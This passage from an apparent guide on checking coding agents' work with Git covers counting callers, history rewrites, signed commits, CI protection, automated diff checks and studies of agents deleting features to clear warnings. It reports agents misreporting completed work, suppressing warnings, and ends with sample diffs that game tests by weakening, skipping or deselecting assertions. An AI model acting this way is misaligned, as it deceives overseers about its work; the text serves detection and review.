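Settings can also hide changes. By default, Git shows an update to a submodule (a repository nested inside the project) only as the old and new commit hashes, however much changed inside it. `--submodule=diff` shows the changed lines. Projects can also have Git run outside programs that convert files to text before comparing them, or that produce the diff in Git's place. `--no-textconv` and `--no-ext-diff` turn these off, respectively.

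### Counting the callers

The agent claimed that there were 12 callers and that it had updated them all. The base commit still has the old code, so the developer can count the direct calls there.

```
$ git grep -cF "pricing.get_price(" 4c1e9a7
4c1e9a7:admin.py:2
4c1e9a7:cart.py:3
4c1e9a7:checkout.py:3
4c1e9a7:invoice.py:2
4c1e9a7:reports.py:2
```

That makes 12, so the agent's count was right. The diff has three changed lines in `cart.py`, three in `checkout.py` and two in `invoice.py`, which makes 8. It doesn't touch `admin.py` or `reports.py`. Opening the diff confirms that all eight lines are calls that now use the new name. A search of the agent's commit for the old name finds the rest:

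```
$ git grep -nw get_price 9e2b5d1
9e2b5d1:admin.py:31:    old = pricing.get_price(item)
9e2b5d1:admin.py:58:    new = pricing.get_price(draft)
9e2b5d1:cart.py:7:# get_price returns the price in cents
9e2b5d1:reports.py:12:    return pricing.get_price(item) * sold
9e2b5d1:reports.py:40:    rows.append(pricing.get_price(item))
```

Four of these are calls to a function that no longer exists. The match in `cart.py` is an outdated but harmless comment. Text search returns matches like this because it doesn't analyze the structure of code. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), a paper on an agent called OpenDev, gives this limitation as a reason to use tools that can distinguish a method call from a variable of the same name.

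An agent can miss a third of the calls to a function. Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to list every call to each of five functions in a Python library. The agent found 67% of the calls with text search and 66% with a language server, a program that parses code and can list the places that use a function. All the calls it listed with the server were real, compared with 76% of those it listed with text search. The perfect score slightly overstates the agent's accuracy, because the same server produced the list of correct calls.

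The developer's search has a gap of its own. Suppose that `api.py` contains these lines:

```
field = request.args["field"]
value = getattr(pricing, "get_" + field)(item)
```

Python's `getattr` looks up a function by name while the program is running. When a visitor requests the field `price`, the program joins `get_` and `price` and looks for `get_price`. The full name appears nowhere in the file, so text search can't find it, and the program works until someone requests a price. Neither the agent nor the developer had counted this thirteenth caller. Outside this repository, a settings file on a server or a row in a database could also supply the name, and a separate project that imports `pricing.py` could call the function directly.

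A language server wouldn't help with the `getattr` line, since the name doesn't exist until the program runs. Language servers can also miss ordinary references. In Xu's tests, one server found 5 of the 15 references to a function and another found 14. The better one returned only the definition until it had opened the other files, so a short list of results may mean that the server hasn't finished reading the project.

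Xu also had agents rename six functions, each used in several files. With text search, they got every rename right. With a language server that returned only locations, they got 67% right, and with one that also quoted the surrounding lines, 83%. The sample is small, with only two or three attempts at each task. Text search's lead over the better server also seems to come from a single comment that kept the old name, which counted as a failure although it wouldn't break anything. The scoring imported the library and searched for leftover names, so it could have missed a caller like the one in `api.py`.

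For a rename, it makes sense to search for the old name first, then for code that builds names, such as `getattr` or the fragment `"get_"`. Running the program can expose some of the uses these searches miss.

### Mistakes in the check itself

A correct command run in the wrong directory returns accurate output about the wrong files. Git can keep several working trees for one repository, each on its own branch, and it is easy to open a terminal in the wrong one. Evdokimova reports doing this more than once and prints the directory before every check.

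A commit on the wrong branch is harder to notice. If the agent had committed to `main`, the test with `^{commit}` would still have succeeded, because the commit would exist. The `git log` command would have listed nothing, since `rename-price` would have had no new commits. `git log --all --oneline -5` lists the five latest commits across all branches, which usually include the stray one.

Evdokimova also takes a clean `git status` as a sign that the agent committed its work. This is weak evidence, because the status is equally clean if the agent never made the edit or discarded it. She then checks the commit log, which shows whether the agent committed the work.

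Agents sometimes include a check in their report, such as a `git grep` command followed by an empty result. Unless the harness displays raw tool results separately from the model's text, the model may have written that output itself, so it is still an unverified claim. Even real output may date from before the last edit. The developer still has to run the command, which takes a few seconds.

Partial success is the easiest mistake to miss, because much of the agent's report is true. Evdokimova advises comparing the agent's list of files with the diff's list, item by item. In the shop example, this would work if the agent had named its files, since `admin.py` and `reports.py` are missing from the diff. But the comparison can miss unfinished work inside a file that did change. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported "7 locations updated" after adding a tooltip, a small pop-up explanation,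 to a set of controls. For one button, it had imported the tooltip into the file but never displayed it. The file was in the diff, so a reviewer who checked only file names would have missed the error, which was visible only in the changed lines.

### Which claims the repository can settle

Once a reviewer has split a report into single claims, it helps to ask how the repository state could show that each claim is false.

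| What repository state can do | Typical claims | In the shop example |
|---|---|---|
| Settle the claim | A file exists or contains a certain line; a commit exists; a branch includes it | The function has its new name; commit 9e2b5d1 exists |
| Support or refute it, without full proof | Every use is updated; a bug is fixed; nothing else changed | The agent updated all the callers |
| Neither support nor refute it | A command ran; a server is running the new version; the user gave permission | All tests pass |

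A claim about "all" or "every" is easier to refute than to confirm. The single leftover call in `admin.py` refutes the agent's claim about the callers, but finding no leftover calls would not have confirmed it, because the search can miss callers like the one in `api.py`. Similarly, one unexpected file in the diff refutes "nothing else changed", but a clean diff doesn't confirm it, because the diff doesn't cover ignored files.

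A claim to have pushed a commit can move from the table's middle row to the top row if the developer runs `git fetch`. Before that, the local repository only records where the server's branch stood at the last contact, which may have been yesterday. Fetching updates that record, so the developer can check whether the server's branch contains the commit.

When an agent claims to have fixed something, the diff may contain the kind of edit the agent reported, but in the wrong place. Yang and colleagues describe a user who wanted an error message to appear on a card for choosing an AI model. The agent edited a similar-looking list on the Settings page instead and reported that the message would now show on the card. To find the mistake, someone had to work out which file draws the card.

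Repository state can't show whether the shop's tests passed, because passing leaves no trace in the files. But the four leftover calls make the claim less reassuring. Each one raises an error when Python reaches it, so if every test did pass on commit 9e2b5d1, the tests probably never ran those lines.

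## Can the repository's record be altered?

The checks on the shop's repository assumed that its history stayed as the agent had left it, but both the agent and the developer can write to that repository. Changing a commit's contents changes its hash, but anyone with write access can set the branch name, the author's name and the date.

A commit stores names and dates as ordinary text. In an example from GitLab (2023), the date is 1688748132, the number of seconds from the start of 1970 to a moment on 7 July 2023. Git takes the name from a setting and normally takes the time from the computer's clock, and it checks neither. A different date would give the commit a different hash, so the hash proves that this commit's date has not been changed, but the date may have been false from the start.

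### How history gets rewritten

Suppose the developer asks the agent to fix the four calls it missed and to take her tax change out of the commit. The agent amends the commit, which creates a new one, 5a80c3f, with the corrected files and the same parent. Git then moves the branch name to the new commit. The old commit, 9e2b5d1, stays in the repository unchanged, but no branch leads to it any more.

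Rebasing does the same to a series of commits by copying each one onto a new parent. Every commit contains its parent's hash, so altering an early commit gives all the later ones new hashes too, even if their own changes stay the same.

Recent versions of Git make it easier to alter the record. Version 2.54 introduced an experimental command, `git history`, that can reword or split a past commit without changing the working tree or the staging area, according to Linuxiac's *Git 2.54 Released With New git history Command*. A reviewer who looks only at the files on disk would see no difference. GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.55.0?* (2026) describes an addition that amends an older commit and updates every other local branch containing it. Version 2.56 can delete a commit from the history.

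A rewrite isn't suspicious in itself. GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.54.0?* (2026) explains that developers commonly tidy their commits before review so that each does one thing and has a clear message. An agent may rewrite commits for the same reason.

If the agent had already pushed 9e2b5d1, it has to force-push 5a80c3f. A server normally accepts a new version of a branch only if it contains the old one, and 5a80c3f doesn't contain 9e2b5d1. A force-push overrides that check and replaces the server's version of the branch.

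### How to notice a rewrite

Git keeps a local log, called the reflog, of the commits that each branch has pointed to:

```
$ git reflog show -2 rename-price
5a80c3f (HEAD -> rename-price) rename-price@{0}: commit (amend): Rename get_price to fetch_price
9e2b5d1 rename-price@{1}: commit: Rename get_price to fetch_price
```

The reflog is good for undoing accidents but weaker as evidence of what an agent did, because it sits in the `.git` directory, which the agent can usually write to. Pushing or cloning a repository doesn't copy the reflog, and by default Git may delete entries after 90 days, or after 30 if they point to commits that the branch no longer contains.

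A hash that the developer noted somewhere else is more reliable. She can ask whether the branch still contains the commit she reviewed:

```
$ git merge-base --is-ancestor 9e2b5d1 rename-price; echo $?
1
```

The command returns 0 if the first commit is part of the branch's history and 1 if it isn't. Here it returns 1, so the branch no longer includes 9e2b5d1. `git diff 9e2b5d1 5a80c3f` shows what changed between the two versions, and for a longer series, `git range-diff` compares the versions commit by commit. If the top-level directory hashes match, the rewrite did not change the final files, only things like messages, dates or how the work was split into commits.

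Someone who has written down a commit's 40-character hash can use it to detect a rewrite, but not to recover the old files. Recovering them takes a copy of the repository, such as a colleague's clone, or the server's copy if the agent can't force-push there. When a clone next fetches a rewritten branch, Git labels the change a "forced update". Neither the hash nor the copy helps with commits that the agent made and replaced before anyone recorded them.

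### The move from SHA-1 to SHA-256

All of this depends on the hash function. Git has used SHA-1 from the start, and in February 2017 researchers demonstrated a collision by producing two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. The attack requires constructing both files, so it can't be used to forge a match for an existing file. But someone could create such a pair, submit the harmless file for review, and later replace it with the other without changing any hash. Git switched to a hardened version of SHA-1 that resists this attack, but its design document still calls SHA-1 weak and warns that future attacks may have no such remedy.

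The replacement for SHA-1 is SHA-256, whose hashes have 64 hexadecimal digits. *Git and SHA-256* (2020) announced that Git could run entirely on SHA-256 by version 2.29, and GitLab reported in 2023 that the project no longer considered it experimental. SHA-1 is still the default in 2026. Git plans to make SHA-256 the default for new repositories in version 3.0, which contributors agreed in September 2026 to release in spring 2027. GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.56.0?* (2026) attributes much of the delay to hosting services. By then, GitLab had supported SHA-256 for about a year, while GitHub had only announced a private beta. In *When should we release Git 3.0?*, carlson (2025) listed the work on letting SHA-1 and SHA-256 repositories exchange data as a possible obstacle to the release.

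Existing repositories will keep SHA-1 until someone converts them. Conversion gives every object a new name, so a commit hash noted beforehand won't match afterwards. The design handles this with a table that maps old names to new ones, which Git builds locally and can verify. The table doesn't strengthen existing signatures over SHA-1 hashes.

### Rules that the server enforces

A single command can move a branch to another commit. GitLab's *Git 2.56.0の新機能とGit 3.0リリース計画の概要* (2026) gives an example that moves a branch from 689f6e8 to c4e9b6b. If the user supplies the expected old value, Git refuses the change if the branch has moved in the meantime. This prevents accidents, but anyone with write access can leave the value out.

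The hosting service accepts an update to a protected branch, such as `main`, only if the new version contains the old one, a second account has approved the pull request, and the required CI checks have passed. These rules are settings of the service, so an agent can't change them by editing files, although an administrator's account can often bypass them. Projects usually leave the agent's own working branch unprotected.

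Branch protection doesn't guarantee that the commit a person reviewed is the one that ends up on `main`. Many services keep an approval valid after new commits unless an administrator changes this setting, so approval of commit 9e2b5d1 might still count for a later commit, 5a80c3f. The merge method can also affect which commit ends up on `main`, and GitHub lets administrators restrict a branch to particular methods.

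| Merge method | What reaches `main` | Does `main` contain the reviewed commit? |
|---|---|---|
| Merge commit | The reviewed commits, and a new commit that joins them to `main` | Yes |
| Squash | One new commit with all the changes combined | No |
| Rebase | A new copy of each commit | No |

After a squash or a rebase, the developer won't find 5a80c3f in the history of `main`, although nobody has tampered with anything. If `main` hadn't moved since the branch started, she can compare top-level directory hashes instead, and they should be identical. Otherwise she has to compare the diffs.

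The approval rule depends on keeping the agent's account separate from the approver's. A hosting service identifies people by their credentials, such as a password or an access token. If the agent opens a pull request from its own account but can also use the developer's login on the same machine, it can approve the request as the developer. To prevent this, a team can give the agent an account that can push to its own branches but can't approve or merge, and keep the approver's credentials off any machine where the agent runs commands. An approval then establishes that someone with the approver's credentials accepted a particular version, though they may not have read it.

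Some services log agents separately even when they share a person's permissions. For example, GitLab runs a request sent to its agent from Slack with the sender's permissions but records it as an agent session. In October 2026, GitLab extended its agent log, in beta, to outside agents such as Claude Code and Codex (GitLab, 2026). The log records the user, agent, project, time and tool calls. It omits the tools' output, apart from short error messages when a call fails, so it could show that an agent had started the tests but usually not what they printed. The log has the advantage of being stored on the platform, outside the agent's reach, rather than in the repository. Truthgate, an experiment on test gaming, also kept its record outside the agent's reach.

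CI needs its own protection because most projects keep its configuration in a file in the repository. A pull request can edit the checks it has to pass, and an agent might delete a failing check. A project can require a named person to approve any change to that file, or have the CI service read the configuration from a protected branch or a separate repository. Access to secrets, such as the key for signing releases, also needs limits. GitLab can restrict each secret to certain branches so that a job on the agent's branch can't read it.

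If the agent can't change the configuration, a passing check shows that the service ran the specified commands on that commit and that they returned exit code 0. But if one of those commands is `make test`, files in the repository still define what it does, and the agent may have changed them.

### Signed commits

A digital signature uses two related numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Git signs a commit by combining the private key with the commit's text:

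$$\sigma = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}},\ m)$$

Here *m* is the commit object without its signature fields. Git stores the signature σ in the commit, and anyone with the public key can check that it is valid for *m*. If any byte of *m* changes, the check fails, so amending a signed commit requires a new signature.

A valid signature shows that someone, or some program, with access to the private key signed exactly those bytes. The signed commit contains the hashes of its top-level directory and parent commit, so the signature also fixes every file in the snapshot and every earlier commit. Git's design document gives this as a benefit of using a secure hash. Because the signature covers the hashes and not the files themselves, a SHA-1 collision would undermine it. Git can also add a second signature over the SHA-256 form of the commit, but older versions of Git treat a commit with only this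 newer signature as unsigned.

A person can sign a commit without having written or read the earlier ones. The signature doesn't guarantee that the recorded name and date are accurate or that the code works. If 9e2b5d1 had been signed, its signature would have been valid even though the program had four broken calls.

Many developers set Git to sign every commit automatically with a key that stays unlocked while they work. If an agent commits from the same machine, its commits carry the developer's signature, and the hosting service marks them as verified. Giving the agent a separate key fixes this. So does a hardware key that requires a touch for each signature, provided the developer checks what she is signing.

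### Signed build records

People who install the shop program may receive a package rather than the source code, and a signed commit doesn't tell them whether the package came from it. A build record supplies that link. in-toto is a specification for signed statements about software, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what such a statement should contain when it describes a build. For the shop it might contain the following:

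| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | `shop-1.4.tar.gz` and its SHA-256 hash |
| Type of statement | SLSA provenance, a description of how a file was built |
| Source | The repository and commit 5a80c3f |
| Instructions | The CI configuration that started the build |
| Builder | The service that ran it |

A checker computes the hash of the package she received and compares it with the subject in the record. She then verifies the signature with the build service's public key, confirms that the builder is one she trusts, and compares the commit with the one that people reviewed. If every check passes, she knows that someone with the service's key signed a statement that this package came from that commit, but she still relies on the service for the statement to be true.

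SLSA grades build services by how well they protect their records from tampering. At the first build level, a record of the build has to exist but needs no signature. At the second, a hosted service generates and signs it. At the third, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the commands that a build runs. The third level matters most with coding agents, because an agent that edits a build script is writing those commands.

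A record of this kind can be perfect even if the package it describes is full of bugs. in-toto also has a format for test results, but the signature still shows only that the key's holder reported those results for that version.

### Marks of AI authorship

None of these signatures shows whether a person or a model wrote the code. The usual mark of AI involvement is a trailer, a line of the form `name: value` at the end of the commit message. By default, Claude Code adds a `Co-Authored-By` line that names Claude, but users can turn this off. Under the Linux kernel's guidelines, contributors should add an `Assisted-by` line with the tool and model, and AI agents must not add `Signed-off-by`, which a person uses to certify that they have the right to submit the code. Some agents instead commit under their own account, so the author field contains the agent's name.

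Commit trailers and the author field are declarations by whoever makes the commit. A missing trailer doesn't show that a person wrote the code, since the tool may not add one or somebody may have reworded the message. A trailer that is present could also be wrong. Signing the commit makes later changes to the trailer detectable, but doesn't show that the trailer is true. A separate user account for the agent is better evidence than the author field if the server authenticated the push.

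Trailers are also coarse. A `Co-Authored-By` line on commit 9e2b5d1 would have covered the developer's tax change as well as the agent's rename.

A fuller approach is to keep the agent's sessions next to the code. Entire, a company led by GitHub's former chief executive Thomas Dohmke, has launched a Git hosting service that stores sessions and prompts in the repository, according to ITPro's *Former GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke’s startup just unveiled a GitHub alternative*. With a complete session, a reviewer could trace an edit to the tool call that made it. But a commit without a session might come from a person or from an agent whose session nobody saved.

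## Which checks can a program run on a diff?

Whenever an agent finishes, a script could run most of the checks that the developer ran by hand on the shop program. The script needs the base commit, the agent's latest commit and a set of rules. Some rules need only the names of the changed files, while others require parsing the code or running an analysis tool on it. The table lists nine checks, roughly in order of increasing effort.

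| Check | Input | What raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Empty diff | Top-level directory hashes of both commits | The hashes match |
| Scope | Changed paths, and a list of paths the task allows | A changed path is not on the list |
| Protected files | Changed paths, and a list of protected paths | A changed path is on the list |
| Deletions | Removed lines, and the names of public functions before and after | Many lines, a whole file or a public function has gone |
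| New dependencies | Names of added packages, and the public package registry | A package is new to the project, or the registry has no such package |
| Secrets | Lines added in each commit | A line looks like a password or key |
| Invisible characters | Characters in the added lines | A character is on a list of invisible ones |
| New warnings | Output of an analysis tool on both commits | A warning appears only for the agent's commit |
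| Structure | Parsed code from both commits | A part that should have stayed the same differs |

### File names

An empty diff usually means the agent failed before committing anything. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 23 rejected pull requests to failures on the AI provider's side, including pull requests with no commits. In one case, Copilot had reached its request limit. A check that flags empty diffs raises a false alarm when the agent was right to change nothing, for example because a colleague had already fixed the bug.

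A scope check works best when the task is narrow. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) gave agents tasks such as completing one function, so the researchers knew which files each task required. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 created unrequested files in 4.67% of the code-writing tasks and changed unrelated files in 1.00%. Running a program can also create cache files or alter text files, so the researchers filtered out the cache files and inspected the altered text files by hand.

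Ordinary requests don't list the files an agent may edit, and enforcing a strict list would raise many false alarms. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 6,728 patches that solved tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python coding tasks. The patches came from 18 models, and 81.5% of the patches edited a test file, which many reviewers would welcome. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) uses a more practical definition of an extra edit, which exempts any import, helper function or type definition that the requested code needs.

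For the shop's rename, a script can produce the list by searching the base commit for `get_price`. All four files changed in commit 9e2b5d1 are on that list, so the scope check passes. Checking whether every file on the list was changed is more useful here, because the agent missed two of them, `admin.py` and `reports.py`.

A scope check also can't detect an unneeded edit inside a permitted file. Goel and colleagues looked for such edits by reverting each block of changed code in turn and rerunning the task's tests, which takes one test run per block. On average, 11% of an agent's code blocks could be reverted without making a test fail. The researchers examined some of these blocks further and found that 89% of those changed what the program did. But the average for developers' own patches was about 14%, so some of these blocks may be useful code that the tests don't exercise.

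A program can check whether a diff changes protected files by comparing the changed paths against a list. In private and internal repositories, GitHub's push rules can reject any commit that touches a listed path (*About rulesets*). Such a rule would protect the CI configuration, but it would also block a lot of ordinary work. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) found that 2,383 of 33,580 pull requests by agents changed CI files. Maintainers merged 67.77% of these, compared with 71.80% of the rest. New features often need matching changes to CI and deployment files, according to *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026).

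Builds succeeded about equally often in both groups, but this is weak evidence that the CI changes were harmless, because the builds may have used the configuration the agent had just changed. A team can ask for a second approval instead of blocking the push, or exempt certain paths from the block. GitHub's *Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions* (2026) gives the example of a rule that blocks JAR files (packages of compiled Java code) everywhere except in the directory where the Gradle build tool keeps its own.

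### Deletions and removed functions

`git diff --numstat` prints the number of lines added to and removed from each file, so a script can flag any commit that removes more than, say, 200 lines. Ogenrwot and Businge suggest that agents' pull requests with heavy deletions may warrant closer review. This check catches an agent that removes a feature instead of repairing it. It gives a false positive when someone asked the agent to remove unused code, or when the agent moved code to another file.

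Even a short deletion can do damage if it removes a public function, which other files or projects may call. A program can find such deletions by parsing the code before and after the change into trees of classes, functions, parameters and statements, and comparing them. In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used such trees to look for 17 kinds of change that could break other code, such as a removed function or an altered parameter. They found at least one in 3.45% of the file changes by agents and 7.40% of those by people. The agents' rate rose to 6.72% for refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does, and to 9.35% for routine chores.

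Two of the researchers checked 94 of the alarms by hand, and one confirmed 90 while the other confirmed 88. A confirmed alarm means that the function's interface changed, not that anything broke, since the function may have had no callers. Some false alarms came from functions defined inside other functions. Outside code can't call these, but they are hard to recognize from the fragment of a file that a diff shows. A checker that parses the whole file can avoid this mistake.

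The check would flag the removal of `get_price` from the shop's code, even though the developer had asked for it. The flag would still be a useful reminder to search for remaining callers.

### Added lines

New dependencies are worth checking because language models sometimes invent package names. An attacker can register an invented name and wait for someone to install the package, which is known as slopsquatting. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models on almost 40,000 programming questions each. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist at the time, and 104 invented names were common to all five models.

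Churilov counted a name as absent only if two different queries both failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and recorded server errors as "unknown". Earlier versions of the study wrongly flagged 26 names because Python code can import a package under a different name from the one used to install it. For example, `import yaml` loads the PyYAML package. A company's private packages would also be missing from the public registry.

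A package that exists may still be the wrong one. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found that half of the names its detector flagged already belonged to low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. A registry lookup would pass these, and flagging them took a trained classifier. Showing a reviewer every new dependency is therefore safer than showing only those missing from the registry.

Many services issue keys with a fixed prefix and length, so a secret scanner can search for them by pattern. The scanner should read every commit, not only the overall diff. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) reports that 3.2% of public commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked secrets, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The figures come from GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, and projects that use Claude Code may also differ from others in other ways.

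A sample key in documentation can set off a false alarm in a secret scanner. Some scanners reduce false alarms by testing whether a key works, but many real secrets can't be tested automatically. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a team that prioritizes only verified secrets will miss 46% of the critical ones.

Invisible characters can make a line of code look different from what the computer runs. If a zero-width space sits inside the word "admin" in a comparison, the line looks right but the comparison always fails. Other invisible characters reverse the direction of text on screen and can make working code look like part of a comment. A script can search the added lines for a fixed list of these characters. Some have legitimate uses, so the script will raise false alarms over Hebrew or Persian text and over emoji that combine several symbols.

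### Warnings and parsed code

Static-analysis tools look for likely errors in code without running it. An old project may already have thousands of warnings, so it is more useful to look for new ones. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes finding them by running Semgrep on the code before and after the pull request. In the shop, the Python tool Pylint would report the four leftover calls to `get_price`.

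A program that compares warnings before and after a change has to match individual warnings, because a pull request that fixes one problem and adds another of the same type leaves the total unchanged. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) reports that 59.70% of the agents' pull requests it studied left the number of issues unchanged, and some of those may have replaced one issue with another. Moved code can raise false alarms, because its old warnings reappear in a new file.

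An agent can also make a warning disappear without fixing the problem. In the tool SonarQube, the comment `//NOSONAR` turns off every warning on its line, as *CodeCureAgent* (2025) explains. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that some agents reduced warnings by moving, removing or suppressing the flagged code. A checker should therefore also flag new suppression comments.

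Structural comparison parses the code into a tree to separate changes in a program's parts from changes in its layout. Reformatting a file may alter hundreds of lines without altering the tree. In an example from *Adversarial Review* (2026), an agent had to add an argument called `header_rows` to a table writer in astropy, a Python library for astronomy. A 24-line patch made only this change and passed tests the agent hadn't seen. A 32-line patch also removed a class variable and added a `read()` method, after a reviewing model asked what would happen if a user called `read()` separately. This longer patch failed the tests. A structural comparison would list the removed variable and the new method as separate items, which are easier to notice than a few lines in a diff.

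Do and colleagues parsed code to check whether agents had changed a function's docstring, the description at its start, when asked only to write the code below it. OpenHands, an open-source agent, changed the docstring in 59.33% of tasks with GPT-5, compared with 2.17% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reworded docstring may be harmless, so many of these could be false alarms. A check that ignored all comments, including docstrings, would avoid these false alarms but would also miss a new `//NOSONAR`, a comment that suppresses SonarQube's warnings on that line.

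### Diff coverage

A more expensive check builds the program, runs its tests and records which lines they execute. Diff coverage is the share of the changed lines that the tests ran:

$$\text{diff coverage} = \frac{\text{changed executable lines run by tests}}{\text{all changed executable lines}}$$

Executable lines exclude comments and blank lines. If an agent changes 40 executable lines and the tests run 34 of them, diff coverage is 34/40, or 85%. The total can hide a poorly tested file. If the tests run all 30 changed lines in one file but only 4 of the 10 in another, coverage is still 85%. Deleted lines don't count because they can't be run, so a commit that only deletes code has no diff coverage percentage.

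A line counts as covered if a test runs it, whether or not the test checks the result. Suppose that a book in the shop should cost 1,200 cents with tax:

```
def test_runs():
    fetch_price(book)

def test_price():
    assert fetch_price(book) == 1200
```

Both tests run the same lines of `fetch_price`, so they give the same coverage. `test_runs` could fail only if the function crashed, so it would still pass if the function left out the tax and returned 1,000 cents. The second test would catch that mistake because it contains an assertion, a statement that makes the test fail if a condition is false.

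Low coverage is informative because a test can't find a fault in a line it never runs. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage for 1,877 merged pull requests by agents. In Python, the projects' existing tests ran 27.0% of the changed lines overall, and in 64.8% of the pull requests they ran none. In Java, they ran 61.5% of the changed lines, but that figure is based on only ten repositories.

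In Python pull requests where agents changed tests, those changes raised average coverage from 24.8% to 34.5%, but only 22.5% of the pull requests gained any coverage. Most of the others added new tests that ran different code. To show this, *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) measures separately how many new lines the whole test suite runs and how many the pull request's own tests run.

Injecting bugs gives a better measure of whether tests check results, because a test with no assertion catches only the faults that cause a crash. Goel and colleagues made 1,962 small faulty changes to patched code and ran the tests on each. The agents' added tests caught 68.1% of the faults, compared with 45.6% for existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests.

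### Repairs that delete the feature

When an automatic check flags some code, an agent can clear the warning by deleting the code instead of repairing it. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) studied how often agents do this. She prepared 30 pull requests, each adding a small feature to one of ten open-source projects, and planted 31 defects in 25 of them. A few defects were visible in the code itself, such as a renamed function with leftover callers. Most broke a project-specific rule, such as a ban on console output in service code or a requirement that every new command have its own test.

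Claude Code worked on each pull request five times with each of three models. In one condition, it worked alone and had to review the change and fix any problems. In another, it received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial rule checker. The findings included the location of each violation and the goal of the repair, but no patch. If problems remained, Claude Code got a second attempt. CodeAssure also raised an alarm if Claude Code deleted a file that the pull request had added. In a third condition, this check was turned off.

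The table shows the share of 125 runs in which the agent removed the defect, kept the feature and left code that compiled. The numbers in brackets are counts of runs in which the defect disappeared because the agent deleted or emptied an added file, or undid a rename that was the feature itself.

| Model | Alone | With the checker, deletion check off | With the full checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 26% (13) | 54% (19) | 69% (7) |
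| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 46% (31) | 70% (29) | 90% (2) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (large) | 45% (44) | 85% (17) | 93% (0) |

Fable, the largest model, deleted features most often when it worked alone. If Wynter had checked only whether the defect was gone, Fable would have scored 80% instead of 45%, ahead of Sonnet at 72%. With the full checker, Sonnet repaired twice as many runs as Fable alone, and cost an average of $0.17 per change compared with Fable's $0.91. Wynter also tested GitHub Copilot's review comments with the two smaller models and found that they made no significant difference to the repair rate.

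The deletion check accounts for part of the improvement. Without it, the findings barely reduced Sonnet's deletions, and Haiku deleted more features with the findings than without them. Adding the check raised the repair rate by 15 percentage points for Haiku and 21 for Sonnet. Fable's gain of 8 points was not statistically significant, partly because nine of its rewrites in one project didn't compile.

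The deletion check looked only for missing or emptied files. Across all conditions, 21 Python repairs kept the file but removed the new behaviour inside it, for example by deleting a validator (code that checks incoming data). These did not count as repairs in the table. Comparing the parsed code would have shown that the validator was missing.

A gap in the checker could also make an agent's work worse. One pull request left four calls to a function without a newly required argument, and CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of its five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped, although it had repaired the defect every time without CodeAssure. Wynter writes that CodeAssure now reports all four calls.

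On the five pull requests with no defect, agents working alone made unnecessary code edits in 64% of Haiku's runs, 80% of Fable's and all of Sonnet's. Fable deleted the feature in its remaining runs. When agents used the checker, it reported nothing to fix, and they left the code alone in all 75 runs. This doesn't show that the checker prevented the edits, because the instructions also differed. Agents working alone were told to look for problems, while the others were told only to fix reported findings.

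Wynter works for the company that develops CodeAssure, and her team wrote both the checker and the program that scored the repairs, though the scoring program did not use the checker. She published the outcome of every run, but the agents' diffs are available only under a confidentiality agreement. Nobody ran the projects' tests on the repaired code, and nobody judged the diffs blind to condition. All three models come from one company. The difference between working alone and using the checker is large and appears with every model, but no independent team has repeated it yet.

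### Rules have to be written first

Wynter also ran nine free analysis tools, with their standard settings, on the same pull requests. Together, the tools found 8 of the 31 defects. The Rust compiler and its companion tool Clippy found six, partly because some planted dependencies formed a loop, which Rust does not allow. The other 23 defects broke rules that no general tool contains, such as which part of a project may import which. CodeAssure detected all 31, some of them only in part, but it had each project's rules, including the types of rule that Wynter had chosen to break. Several of the free tools also accept custom rules.

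The nine checks in the first table and diff coverage don't need a language model, and anyone can repeat them on the same commits with the same rules and tool versions. Some results may still change between runs. A package registry's data may change, so a dependency check should store the registry's response and its date. Diff coverage may vary because tests that depend on timing or a network may run different lines each time. Each check covers only a property that someone wrote down. If the developer's new tax rate in `pricing.py` were wrong, every one of these checks could pass, because none of their rules contains the right rate.

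## Can a diff show that an agent gamed its tests?

A test can supply the right answer that those general rules lack. The shop's `test_price` fails unless a book costs 1,200 cents with tax, so it would expose a wrong rate in `pricing.py`. But an agent can usually edit the tests as well as the program, and it can read the 1,200 in the test file. Test gaming is making tests pass by some means other than a correct general solution. It is a form of reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a good score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. Wrong code can also pass weak tests without any gaming, which is a separate problem.

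### Forms of gaming that a diff can show

Suppose `fetch_price` leaves out the tax and returns 1,000 cents for the book. `test_price` fails, and the developer asks the agent to make the tests pass. Each change below would make them pass without adding the tax.

The agent can weaken the assertion until the wrong price satisfies it:

```
-    assert fetch_price(book) == 1200
+    assert fetch_price(book) > 0
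```

It can tell pytest, the program that runs the shop's tests, to skip this one:

```
+@pytest.mark.skip(reason="unreliable")
 def test_price():
```

It can replace the expected output with whatever the program returns:

```
-    assert fetch_price(book) == 1200
+    assert fetch_price(book) == 1000
```

It can change the test configuration so that pytest no longer selects the test:

```
 [pytest]
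+addopts = --deselect tests/test_pricing.py::test_price
```

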